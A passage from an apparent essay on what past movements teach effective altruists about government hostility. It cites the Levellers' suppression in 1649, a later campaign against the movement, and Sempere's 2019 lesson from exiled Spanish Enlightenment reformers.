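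Government hostility may matter more than the five forum cases suggest, because the author deliberately left out movements that a state had crushed. One was the Levellers, English radicals whose leaders the new republic imprisoned in 1649. The author thought such treatment of effective altruists very unlikely but no longer implausible. Sixteen months later the Trump administration began its campaign against them, though it used memes and memos rather than arrests. Sempere had drawn a related lesson in 2019 from Spain's Enlightenment reformers, many of whom took posts under Napoleon's occupation and went into exile when the French lost. He advised effective altruists not to align themselves completely with the losing side of a political fight, though this advice is hard to follow when their opponents start the fight.
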